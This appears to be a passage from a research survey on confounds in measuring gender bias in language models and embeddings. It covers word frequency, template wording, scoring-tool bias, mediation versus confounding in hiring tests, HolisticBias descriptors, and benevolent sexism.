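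Word frequency can greatly distort gender scores. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) randomly deleted sentences containing "he" until the word appeared only a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times. The frequency of "she" hardly changed. They scored more than 4,000 words from the Glasgow Norms. With GloVe, once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" looked more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could look more male than "wrestler". Scores for wealth, based on closeness to "rich" and "poor", shifted similarly.

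A list builder can reduce the problem by matching positive words, negative words and job titles on frequency, though this may mean discarding rare words, including many official job titles. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) can also be used instead of similarity. In the 2023 study, PMI scores showed no clear dependence on frequency, although they leaned slightly male throughout. PMI scores are noisy for rare words, and they reflect only direct co-occurrence, so they can miss an association that writers express through synonyms.

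These experiments apply directly only to embeddings, not to translators or chat models. Word frequency may still affect those systems in a different way, because a system with few training examples of a word has little information about it and may default to "he". The shuffled-text test could separate the causes only if researchers had the training text and could afford to retrain the system.

### Gender associations that remain after filtering

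Another approach is to measure each word's gender association in a system's training text and keep only words with almost none. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?*, did this for whole sentences with a method called Un-StereoEval. They counted how often words appear within a few words of "she" and "he" in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Each word's score is

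δ(word) = PMI(word, "she") − PMI(word, "he")

A positive score means the word leans female. Each sentence was given the score of the word with the strongest lean in either direction, and was rejected if that lean exceeded a limit. One gendered word is enough to exclude a sentence, even if the others are neutral.

They applied this filter to two existing tests about occupations, WinoBias and Winogender, and also built new sets of test sentences. For the new sets, they chose 500 words with scores close to zero and asked ChatGPT to use each one in short sentences containing "he" or "she". They then swapped the pronoun to make minimal pairs and removed pairs in which either version sounded unnatural. Six people checked 100 sentences from each new set and judged 97% of them neutral on average.

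The researchers counted a model as fair on a sentence if neither the male nor the female version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. They report that 28 models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo, were fair on only 9% to 41% of the sentences. Results on small filtered sets ranged more widely, from 3% to 44%. Even for a sentence expressing appreciation that "he's here" or "she's here", 22 of the 28 models gave the male version a higher probability.

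Filtering made little difference to measured fairness on the new sentences. On the shortest set, using the stricter of two limits changed no listed model's fairness by more than 1.4 percentage points. This is a weak test of the filter, though, because the researchers had written those sentences to be neutral and the filter removed only 16% of them. In Winogender, which they had not written to be neutral, filtering raised one model's fairness by 12 points.

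Belem and colleagues looked for hidden patterns in the sentences and found nothing obvious. But part of the remaining preference for "he" has a simple explanation. Their word score can be rewritten as

δ(word) = log [p(word, "she") / p(word, "he")] − log [p("she") / p("he")]

The last term subtracts the overall frequencies of the pronouns, so a score of zero means that the ratio of "she" to "he" is the same near the word as in the text as a whole, not that the two are equally common near it. In Wikipedia, "he" is about 3.4 times as common as "she". A model that reproduced text with that ratio would prefer "he" by about the same factor near a perfectly neutral word, and would fail the 1.65 test.

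The male default can't explain all the results, because some models often preferred "she". MPT 30B favoured the female version of the shortest new sentences by 58 percentage points, but the male version of filtered WinoBias sentences by 72 points. The overall frequency of the pronouns is the same in both cases, so the type of sentence must matter too. WinoBias is about people at work, while the new sentences cover everyday topics.

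The filter also scores words one at a time, so it can miss a gendered phrase whose individual words are not gendered. It leaves out very common function words, which carry much of the grammar. Some of the models were trained on text other than the Pile, and the same words may have different associations in that text.

Removing an obviously gendered word can also expose associations in the rest of the sentence. Sabir and Sharma had a language model complete sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by" with "him" or "her". Across their collection, GPT-2 XL favoured "him" by 51% to 48%. When they replaced the job titles with "someone", it favoured "her" by 60% to 40%. They also report that nouns are more associated with women and verbs with men, but the result for verbs reverses with some of the embeddings they used.

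The remedy for a word list is to filter it by co-occurrence with pronouns and then subtract the system's general preference for each pronoun, much as Shrestha and colleagues did with masked sentences. Filtering can remove most of a test set, and only 26% of WinoBias remained under the stricter limit. Subtracting the general preference also removes the male default from the score, so a researcher should report that default separately. In Korean, the co-occurrence counts may be low because speakers often omit pronouns.

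### Rank in a job list labelled neutral

Job titles differ in prestige, pay and required education even when no one labels them positive or negative. These differences can be large compared with the effect of gender, as they were for occupation and education in the OLMo 3 stories. A translator that writes "he" for "surgeon" may be responding to the number of male surgeons, the job's prestige or the education it requires.

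Rank also reintroduces trait stereotypes into the list. *HumT DumT* cites research in which ratings of status and competence had an average correlation of 0.9. If people see doctors and judges as highly competent, a list of such titles may measure the association of men with competence as well as with those jobs.

People with the same job title can differ in rank. Wan and Chang sampled 120 biographies of women and 120 of men for each profession, and still found more agentic language about men. The gaps were largest for pastors, architects and software engineers. An "architect" can be the head of a firm or a junior employee, so some of the difference could reflect seniority rather than how writers describe men and women of equal rank.

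A researcher can check for an effect of rank by comparing jobs that have similar shares of women but different pay. If the share of "she" falls as pay rises, the list isn't neutral in rank. It would help to match job titles on pay, education and prestige, or to include all three in a regression alongside women's share of the job.

Regression has trouble separating factors that are closely related, however. When two factors have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated effect is multiplied by

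1 / (1 − r²)

If two factors have a correlation of 0.9, a researcher would need about 5.3 times as many job titles (1 / (1 − 0.81)) to estimate each effect as precisely as if the factors were unrelated. Pay, education and prestige may be less strongly correlated, but a list of 20 or 40 jobs is unlikely to separate them well.

### Small changes in wording

Even a good word list gives different scores in different templates. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, measured how many positive and negative traits the language model RoBERTa linked more strongly with men than with women. Their score already corrects for the model's general preference for male or female words. They began with a template of the form "[person] is [trait]" and reworded it:

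| Template | Positive traits linked with men | Negative traits linked with men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 22% | 21% | +1 |
| was | 67% | 71% | −4 |
| can be described as | 6% | 3% | +3 |

Changing "is" to "was" turns a model that links most traits with women into one that links most traits with men. The difference between positive and negative traits varies by only about 8 points, while the percentages themselves vary by more than 60 points. Comparing two lists in the same template is therefore safer than quoting either list's score alone, although here even the difference changes direction.

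Tests that state gender explicitly are also sensitive to wording. Seshadri and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier and tested it on seven of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's emotion templates, then on 40 rewordings. Thirteen rewordings changed the conclusion. Nine removed a significant lean towards men, three created such a lean, and one reversed it.

Mentioning gender in the prompt has a particularly strong effect. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested six open models on physical attributes such as "strong" and "long hair". They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an explicit instruction. They measured the shift between two prompts by adding up the sizes of the changes in the shares of "he", "she" and "they" and halving the total. For example, if "he" falls from 70% to 20% and "they" rises from 10% to 60%, the shift is (50 + 50)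 / 2 = 50 points. The average shift for most models was about 50 points.

The models used "they" more and "he" less when the prompt looked more like a bias test. Gao and Kreiss suggest that the models had learned how text about gender bias is usually written, but they don't claim that the models knew they were being tested. Either way, a test that openly asks about gender may underestimate how often a model defaults to "he" in ordinary use.

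The answer format can even change how models rank on bias. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small models on 360 questions from the BBQ test, presented as multiple-choice questions, rating scales and open questions. Mistral 7B was the most biased on multiple choice and the least biased on open questions, where models more often avoided choosing a gender. On the rating scales, strong answers in opposite directions partly cancelled out, so an average near zero could hide many stereotyped answers.

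Newer models may still have this problem. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to rate places on qualities such as intelligence. In one setting, reversing the rating scale raised its refusal rate for intelligence from 10% to 61%, although the ratings it did give remained tightly clustered. The study isn't about gender, but refusals could also distort a gender test, as discarded neutral translations can, by changing the mix of words among the remaining answers.

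Wording matters less in some tests. *SPAGBias* (2026) used five versions of a prompt to test which spaces six language models associate with women or men. Changing the wording had minimal effect where a model had a significant gender lean. Strong associations may therefore survive rewording better than weak ones, which is a reason to check how stable each result is instead of dismissing every template test.

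The usual remedy is to put every word into many templates, as Chen and colleagues did with jobs, and report the range of results as well as the average. The templates should also vary the pronoun's formality, since it affected Google's Korean results. The average still depends on which templates the researcher writes. *BiasTestGPT* (2023) found that a few handwritten templates can lead to different conclusions than a large collection of more natural sentences written by ChatGPT does.

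Amini and colleagues instead start with existing sentences and change the gender of one noun. Their program follows the grammatical links in the sentence to change articles and adjectives too, turning *el programador talentoso* into *la programadora talentosa* ("the talented programmer"). This preserves the variety of real writing but can produce very unlikely sentences, such as one about a man giving birth to six babies.

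### Different words and different metrics

Two careful researchers can follow the same rules and still choose different words. Google wrote "she" for about 47% of the 124 positive Korean words in sentences with *kyay*. If those words were a random sample from all suitable positive words, the standard error would be

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 124) = 0.045

If the words were a random sample, another list of 124 words could easily give a result up to 9 points higher or lower. Real lists aren't random samples, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

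Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, examined three sources of variation. They trained each type of embedding 32 times with different random starting values, used 23 pairs of gender words such as "father" and "mother", and applied three scoring rules. Two rules measure a word's closeness to the gender pair in slightly different ways. The third counts how many of the word's 100 nearest neighbours lean towards each gender.

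Most scores were fairly stable when only the random starting values changed, although unstable words were about ten times as common in the full vocabulary as among 10,000 frequent words. The three rules mostly disagreed about individual words, but their scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92. Changing the rule may therefore affect the rough ordering of words less than it affects any single word's score.

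Words chosen to represent the same concept, such as science or family, also gave consistent results. Du and colleagues measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the words' scores rise and fall together:

α = t / (t − 1) × (1 − sum of the words' variances / variance of their total)

A high Cronbach's alpha shows that the words in a list behave alike, but not that they measure what the researcher intended. A list of eight words for kindness, labelled "positive", might have a high alpha but measure warmth. A varied list of positive traits could have a lower alpha and represent positive words better.

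The combination of dataset and metric matters as well. *Choose Your Lenses* tested one classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. The researchers left the classifier unchanged and balanced women and men within each occupation in the test data, either by repeating biographies or by removing some. The table shows three common measures of bias, for which a larger number means more bias:

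| Measure | Original test data | Balanced by repeating | Balanced by removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| independence: are predictions unrelated to gender? | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| separation: do people in the same job get the same predictions? | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| sufficiency: is a predicted job equally likely to be right for women and men? | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

Balancing by either method reduced the first two measures. But sufficiency fell when the researchers repeated biographies and rose almost fivefold when they removed some. A team that reported only one of these results could describe the same classifier as much less biased or much more biased than before.

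*Choose Your Lenses* also cites work by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues in which WEAT scores didn't correlate with bias in practical tasks. An embedding test may therefore be a poor guide to what a translation or hiring tool will do.

Publishing the word list lets other people repeat a test with different words. A researcher can also split the list randomly in half many times and count how often both halves support the same conclusion. This shows whether the result depends on individual words, but it doesn't detect a fault that affects the whole list, such as too many words about warmth. Reporting several metrics also helps, provided the researcher decides in advance which one fits the harm being studied.

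### A scoring tool that responds to gender

Many tests use a classifier to score text that another system wrote, and the classifier may itself treat women and men differently. Seshadri and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier that scored sentences about men significantly higher in six of the seven original templates. Jentzsch and Turan found a gender difference in 57 classifiers, which suggests that this problem is common.

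If a classifier adds a fixed amount g to every text about a woman, then

measured gap = real gap in the texts + g

Suppose stories about women are really 5 points more favourable than stories about men, but the classifier scores any text about a woman 4 points lower than the same text about a man. The measured gap would then be 1 point, and a researcher might conclude that the text generator treats women and men almost equally.

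The regard gap of 0.20 standard deviations in the base version of OLMo 3 is small enough that a biased classifier could have produced much of it. Gadhia and colleagues scored every training stage with the same tools, so a constant classifier error would cancel when they compared stages. The error wouldn't cancel if it depended on the style of the text and training changed that style.

A researcher can test the classifier as Jentzsch and Turan did, by swapping the gender words in each text and scoring it again. Any change in the score must come from the classifier. If the classifier adds g to texts about one gender, averaging the two scores adds g/2 to every text, which removes the error from the gap between women and men. The researcher can also replace the person with "XYZ", as Sheng and colleagues did for their annotators.

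Swapping gender words works less well for texts about pregnancy or for languages in which many words change with gender. It also treats every effect of the gender words as an error, although some sentences mean something different about a woman than about a man.

Language models that label answers need the same scrutiny. In the study by Merzlyakova and colleagues, another model sorted the open-ended answers into "man", "woman" or "unknown". It may have put too many into "unknown", which would make the models that wrote the answers look less biased. People can check a sample of such labels, ideally with the gender words hidden.

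### Signs and remedies

| Confound | Sign that it is present | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trait content | "kind" and "decisive" get different pronouns | balance both kinds of trait within each polarity |
| Word frequency | common and rare words lean in different directions | match the lists on frequency |
| Leftover gender association | words appear unusually often near "she" or "he" | filter by co-occurrence and report the male default separately |
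| Job rank | "she" becomes rarer as pay rises among jobs with similar shares of women | match titles on pay, education and prestige |
| Template or answer format | the score changes after a rewording | put every word in many templates and report the range |
| Word choice and metric | random halves of the list, or two metrics, disagree | publish the words and choose the metrics in advance |
| Scoring tool | a text's score changes when only its gender words change | average the scores of both versions |

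## When does controlling for occupation or sentiment hide real bias?

Controlling for occupation removes a distortion when the system under test didn't choose the jobs in the texts, but if it did choose them, the control removes evidence of bias. Matching words on sentiment, or leaving some words out, can also hide evidence, because the bias may be that the system praises women and men for different things.

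### Confounds and mediators

A causal diagram uses arrows to show what affects what. Suppose a researcher collects biographies and has a classifier rate how favourable they are:

gender ← choice of biographies → job → rating

If the source has many male surgeons and few female ones, gender and occupation are correlated before the classifier runs. Occupation is a confound here because the classifier did not create that correlation.

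Now suppose a text generator is told only to write about "a woman" or "a man", and invents everything else:

gender → job → rating

The generator chooses the job partly because of the gender, so the job is a mediator, a step through which gender affects the rating. Either diagram can also have an arrow straight from gender to the rating. That arrow is the direct effect, which is all of gender's effect on the rating that doesn't pass through the job.

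The word "surgeon" can therefore be a confound in one test and a mediator in another, depending on who put it in the text. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) recommends ignoring an effect that comes from a confound and always counting a direct effect as discrimination. Whether an effect through a mediator is acceptable depends on the mediator. A job is hard to defend as an acceptable mediator when the generator was given no information about the person except their gender.

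### A fair description of an unfair job

Suppose the generator writes about 100 women and 100 men. It makes most of the women assistants and most of the men managers, but describes everyone in the same job equally well. These invented ratings run from 0 to 100:

| | Managers | Assistants | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| women | 30 people, rated 80 | 70 people, rated 60 | 66 |
| men | 70 people, rated 80 | 30 people, rated 60 | 74 |

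The total effect of being a woman is 66 − 74 = −8 points. The direct effect is zero because women and men in the same job get the same rating. The whole gap comes from the different mix of jobs women and men hold (20 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −8). A researcher who holds the job fixed will report no bias.

The split between direct and indirect effects is less clear when the effect of gender varies by occupation. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) uses definitions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The natural direct effect is the change in the outcome when gender changes but each mediator keeps its original value. The natural indirect effect is the change that comes only through the mediators.

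Suppose the generator rates female managers 70 and female assistants 64, and everything else stays the same. Women now average 65.8, so the total effect is −8.2. The direct effect depends on whose jobs the researcher holds fixed:

with the men's jobs: 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 4 = −5.8

with the women's jobs: 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 4 = −0.2

The second figure looks like fair treatment, although every female manager loses 10 points. It is small because the generator made so few female managers, so the sorting also hides the penalty. Reporting the −10 and the +4 separately avoids this.

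### Sorting in a hiring test

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, found this kind of sorting in six mid-sized open language models. For each of 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal, they asked the model which of two equally qualified candidates to interview, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X". The share of women chosen ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma.

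The researchers then adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose women for exactly half of the jobs, which made every model balanced by the usual score. But between 21% and 38% of the women would have had to change occupation for women and men to have the same distribution across occupations.

Most models also chose women for lower-paid jobs. The gap in advertised wages was 9 log points for Llama 3.1, or about 9%, and 84 log points for Ministral, which means that the jobs it gave women paid about 57% less. Llama 3 instead showed a 16% advantage for women. Controlling for occupation would remove whatever part of these gaps comes from sorting women and men into different occupations, including much of what an applicant would care about.

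### The case for holding the job fixed

A test should attribute to gender only what gender causes. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, warn that a regression can appear to show discrimination where there is none if it omits a relevant factor that is correlated with race, as a loan applicant's payment history may be.

Misreading the gap can lead a developer to make a fair classifier unfair. Suppose the −8 points in the example had come from a classifier scoring biographies that someone else collected. A developer who mistook the gap for prejudice might add 8 points to every text about a woman. The averages would then match, but a female manager would get 88 and a male manager 80.

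A direct effect is also harder to excuse. If a system rates "she is a surgeon" below "he is a surgeon", its developer can't blame the labour market. So the controlled comparison is the right way to test whether the system treats a woman and a man in the same job differently.

### The case against

When a system chooses people's jobs, those choices are part of the behaviour being tested, so controlling for occupation hides any bias in them. Jung and colleagues call this included-variable bias. Their main example is the 1971 United States Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees, and the court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have shrunk the racial gap by comparing only people with the same schooling, even though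 the diploma rule itself was in dispute.

Redlining is a starker case because the discrimination was deliberate. Lenders denied mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods, so an analysis that controlled for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination.

Unfairness can also enter at an earlier stage. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) note that discriminatory policing can give equally qualified applicants different criminal records, so an employer's race-neutral rule can still produce unequal results. In the published version, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) report a field experiment in which racial discrimination accumulated over several rounds of hiring. Similarly, one language model might draft a woman's profile with a junior title, and a second might then rank the profile fairly by title. A test of the second model with titles held fixed would show no bias,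 even though the junior title lowered her ranking.

The same argument applies to compliments. If a model praises women for their looks and men for their work, comparing only compliments about looks may show equal warmth for both genders. The subject of the compliment is also a mediator, and it may account for most of the bias.

The total effect answers the question of whether people get something different from the system because of their gender. Neither question replaces the other, and both matter in law. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) explains that EU law prohibits both direct discrimination, which is based on a protected characteristic, and indirect discrimination, which concerns a practice's effects, whether or not they were intended. Direct discrimination can be justified only in a few narrow cases.

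How much bias a control hides varies. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders* (2021) estimated how gender affects whether people in a standard dataset earn more than $50,000, with occupation as the mediator. Only a small part of the effect ran through occupation, so holding occupation fixed would have hidden little. In stories where the model picks the gender, as in the OLMo 3 study, gender and occupation are so strongly linked that controlling for occupation could hide a great deal.

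### Controlling only for what is relevant

Jung and colleagues propose a compromise for decisions that have a measurable purpose. They first use all the available information to estimate the chance that a decision will succeed, for example that a borrower will repay. They then compare groups while holding only that estimate fixed, so a diploma affects the comparison only as far as it predicts the outcome.

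An analysis of 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York found that police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon. The gap was substantially larger than the one from an ordinary regression that controlled for everything on record, so those controls had hidden part of it.

A company could test a hiring model this way by comparing women and men with the same predicted performance instead of the same job history. It would have to predict performance carefully, since managers' ratings of past performance may themselves be biased. The method does not work for invented characters, because a fictional woman has no future performance that would justify making her an assistant. A developer could still argue that stories should resemble the real workforce, but that is a claim about realism, which one can check against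 employment figures.

### What a cleaned word list can't detect

Removing words about appearance, wealth or disability from a sentiment list helps isolate sentiment, but a test using that list can't detect any bias that a system expresses through those words. For example, a translation system could use "she" for half of the words about conduct and for nearly every word about looks, and it would still get a perfect score on a list containing only conduct words.

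Comments about politicians show how much this can matter. *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit* (Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) analysed about 10 million comments from 2018 and 2019. Everyone discussed had the same broad occupation, and sentiment was almost equal, with an average valence of 0.325 for comments about men and 0.314 for comments about women, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations.

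The researchers then took the 100 descriptive words that leaned most towards each gender, and two annotators sorted them by subject:

| Subject | Words leaning to women | Words leaning to men |
|---|---|---|
| body | 19% | 3% |
| clothing | 7% | 0% |
| family | 6% | 0% |
| profession or political belief | 7% | 20% |

A screen for appearance that also covered clothing would delete 26 of the 100 words for women and three of those for men, removing much of the clearest difference between the lists before the test began. The lists aren't perfectly comparable, because the men's words had much weaker gender associations, but "pantsuit" and "facelift" near the top of the women's list are hard to dismiss.

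Commenters also referred to men and women by different names. They used a surname alone in 70% of mentions of men and 22% of mentions of women, and a first name alone in 2% of mentions of men and 25% of mentions of women. Comparing only the adjectives in the comments would miss this difference. The software used to identify politicians picked the correct woman in only half of a hand-checked sample, so the data miss many comments about women.

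Cho and colleagues objected on ethical grounds to labelling "poor" as negative or "pretty" as positive. That objection doesn't rule out testing the words without such labels.

### HolisticBias and descriptors in their own right

*I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) introduces HolisticBias, a dataset built around this kind of word. It has 594 descriptors on 13 axes, including ability, age, body type, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. One axis contains nonsense words such as "blicket", to test how a model responds to a descriptor it has never seen. The team expanded an initial list with related words from embeddings and a dictionary database, then asked more than two dozen people, including members of the groups concerned, to suggest additions. The team marked terms that a community dislikes and left out slurs.

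Each descriptor goes with 30 nouns for people and 26 templates, such as "Hi! I'm [noun phrase]", for about 460,000 sentences. The researchers gave these to chatbots and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each reply had any of 217 styles, such as "sympathetic" or "sarcastic". Their bias score measures how much the styles vary between descriptors:

bias = average over templates of [ sum over styles of the variance, across descriptors, of that style's average probability ]

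A score of zero would mean that the chatbot replies in the same mix of styles whichever descriptor a person uses. Smith and colleagues define bias as any difference in this mix between descriptors, and leave users of the dataset to decide which differences are harmful.

Sympathy was the largest source of variation. BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot from Meta, told both a woman who was hard of hearing and a father who was autistic that it was sorry to hear that. When the researchers retrained the larger version to vary its style less, its overall bias fell by 24% and the part due to sympathy fell by more than half, but the part due to hateful styles rose. These chatbots are several years old, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

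The nouns already include ten for women, such as "mother", eleven for men, such as "father", and nine that leave gender open, such as "parent". But the published score averages over the nouns, so it can't show whether a descriptor affects women and men differently. A researcher could calculate this for each descriptor:

extra effect for women = (women's score − men's score with this descriptor) − (the same difference averaged over all descriptors)

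Suppose a chatbot gives sympathetic replies to 50% of deaf women and 30% of deaf men, and that across all descriptors women get sympathy 5 percentage points more often than men. The extra effect for deaf women is 20 − 5 = 15 points. A test with no disability words in its descriptor list would miss this kind of bias.

For a gender-open test, the researcher could put "affluent" and "working-class" into "S/he is [word]" and compare how often a translator chooses "she". The researcher would report the result as a finding about wealth alone and leave it out of any total for positive or negative words.

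"Bro" has no female equivalent on the list, so matched nouns like "mother" and "father" are safer. Some descriptors, such as "mustachioed", already imply a gender. With 594 descriptors, about 30 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance even if a system had no bias. The terms are in American English. They never appear in pairs, so testing "homeless and disabled" would require new sentences.

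### Praise that a sentiment score counts as fair treatment

BlenderBot's sympathy was patronising but not hostile. Psychologists call the equivalent attitude towards women benevolent sexism. It means attributing admirable qualities such as purity or tenderness to women as a class, often in protective terms, and using those qualities to justify restricting what women do. Hostile sexism means degrading women, blaming them or trying to control them.

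The standard questionnaire, by Peter Glick and Susan Fiske, measures both hostile and benevolent sexism. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reprints some of its statements, including the hostile "Women are too easily offended" and the benevolent "Women should be cherished and protected by men". A tool that looks up words one at a time would probably rate the benevolent statement as positive because of "cherished" and "protected".

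A better sentiment tool wouldn't solve the problem, because hostile and benevolent sexism can occur together. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) classifies speeches with a separate flag for each, so a speech can have either, both or neither. On a single sentiment scale, a speech that idealised mothers and insulted women who wanted to vote could average out as neutral.

Favourable stereotypes can do harm. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* cites psychological research finding that people rarely gain power or authority by seeming warm and likeable. People who reward women for being caring also tend to penalise women who aren't. A sentiment score misses these harms because it counts both "kind" and "capable" as positive.

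One conflict in that study shows how a test for hostile language can miss such a bias. The narrator, a man, refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts that the degree is worth the rent and debt. All four models judged him not at fault when the partner was a man, but three blamed him when the partner was a woman. Llama's response, for example, criticised him for putting his own finances ahead of his girlfriend's educational goals. Nobody insults the woman, and the change favours her, but the man faces a stricter standard because of her gender. Across the study, the other person's gender had a stronger effect in conflicts about relationships and communication than in family conflicts.

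Calling one nurse "kind" does no harm. Evidence of a stereotype comes from a pattern across many texts, especially if "kind" replaces words about skill when the job is the same. Researchers therefore need to record what the praise is about as well as its polarity.

### What a model assumes about competence

A pleasant answer can also assume that the reader knows very little. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such assumptions in three small open models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

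They first had to decide which facts about a person should count as relevant to competence. They chose profession, education and being an adult rather than a child, and treated gender, race and income as irrelevant. They consider an attribute irrelevant if it shouldn't change a rational person's estimate of someone's expertise when profession and education are held constant. Income is the most debatable choice, because within a profession it often rises with experience.

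Their internal measure is an expertise score. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and the average for sentences by beginners. This difference is a direction in the model's activations, and the score is how far a new prompt lies along it. To check that this direction affects the models' behavior, they shifted the models' activations along it. In a hiring task, this raised the share of candidates that Gemma-2-2B accepted from 50% to 75%, and shifting them the opposite way lowered it to 25%.

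The behavioural measure is the reading level of the model's answers, based on sentence length and word difficulty. The researchers asked 100 work-related questions for each of 20 professions and added a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman". In a second version, the person asking also stated a relevant profession.

Prompts that give only a person's gender come close to measuring a total effect, and prompts that also state the person's profession come close to measuring a direct effect. If a prompt says only that the person is a woman, the model may treat her as less likely to be a developer and lower its estimate of her expertise. If she also says that she is a developer, her gender can no longer affect the estimate in this way. Stating the profession usually reduced the differences between groups in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but often increased them in Gemma-2-9B.

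Reading level differed significantly by income but not by gender. The paper is inconsistent about the internal score. Fuentes and Mueller write in the main text that it responds to gender, but in the caption to the main results, which cover both measures, they report no significant differences by gender or race. The caption may refer only to reading level, since they describe racial differences in the internal score in the text. Or gender gaps in different professions may cancel out in the average, since the gaps described in the appendix vary widely by profession and model.

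The hiring task has the same problem. The main text describes internal differences between demographic groups, while the appendix reports no significant differences by race or gender in either the internal scores or the hiring rates. The models judged 111 résumés for an IT job under names that suggested different races and genders. Averaging the published figures over race gives this comparison:

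| Model | Women hired | Men hired | Women's expertise score | Men's expertise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48% | 49% | 34.93 | 35.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77% | 79% | 67.19 | 67.15 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 95% | 0.167 | 0.164 |

The scores are comparable only within a row, because each model has its own scale. Men score slightly higher in the first model and women in the other two. The study therefore provides no evidence of a gender gap in behaviour, and evidence of an internal gap only for certain professions and models. Internal gaps don't always favour men. In Gemma-2-9B, the internal score was considerably lower for white men than for other groups, and among the highest for Black and Hispanic women.
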